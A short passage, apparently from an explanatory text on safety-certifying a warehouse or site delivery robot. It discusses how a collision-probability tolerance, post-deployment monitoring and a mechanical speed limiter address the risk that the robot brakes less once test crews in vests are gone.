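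Widened intervals cover the missing context if the change stays within the declared limit. If the tester allowed the corridor's collision probability to rise by 0.004, the certificate would remain valid when less frequent braking raised that probability from 0.002 to 0.006. But the tester sets this limit, and no test run with vests can show whether 0.004 is enough. Monitoring can detect the change in braking, but only after the robot has started working without the crew.

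For protection starting with the first delivery, the owner needs a limit that holds regardless of what the robot sees. A mechanical speed limiter, for example, could make a collision at the blind corner harmless even if the robot doesn't brake.
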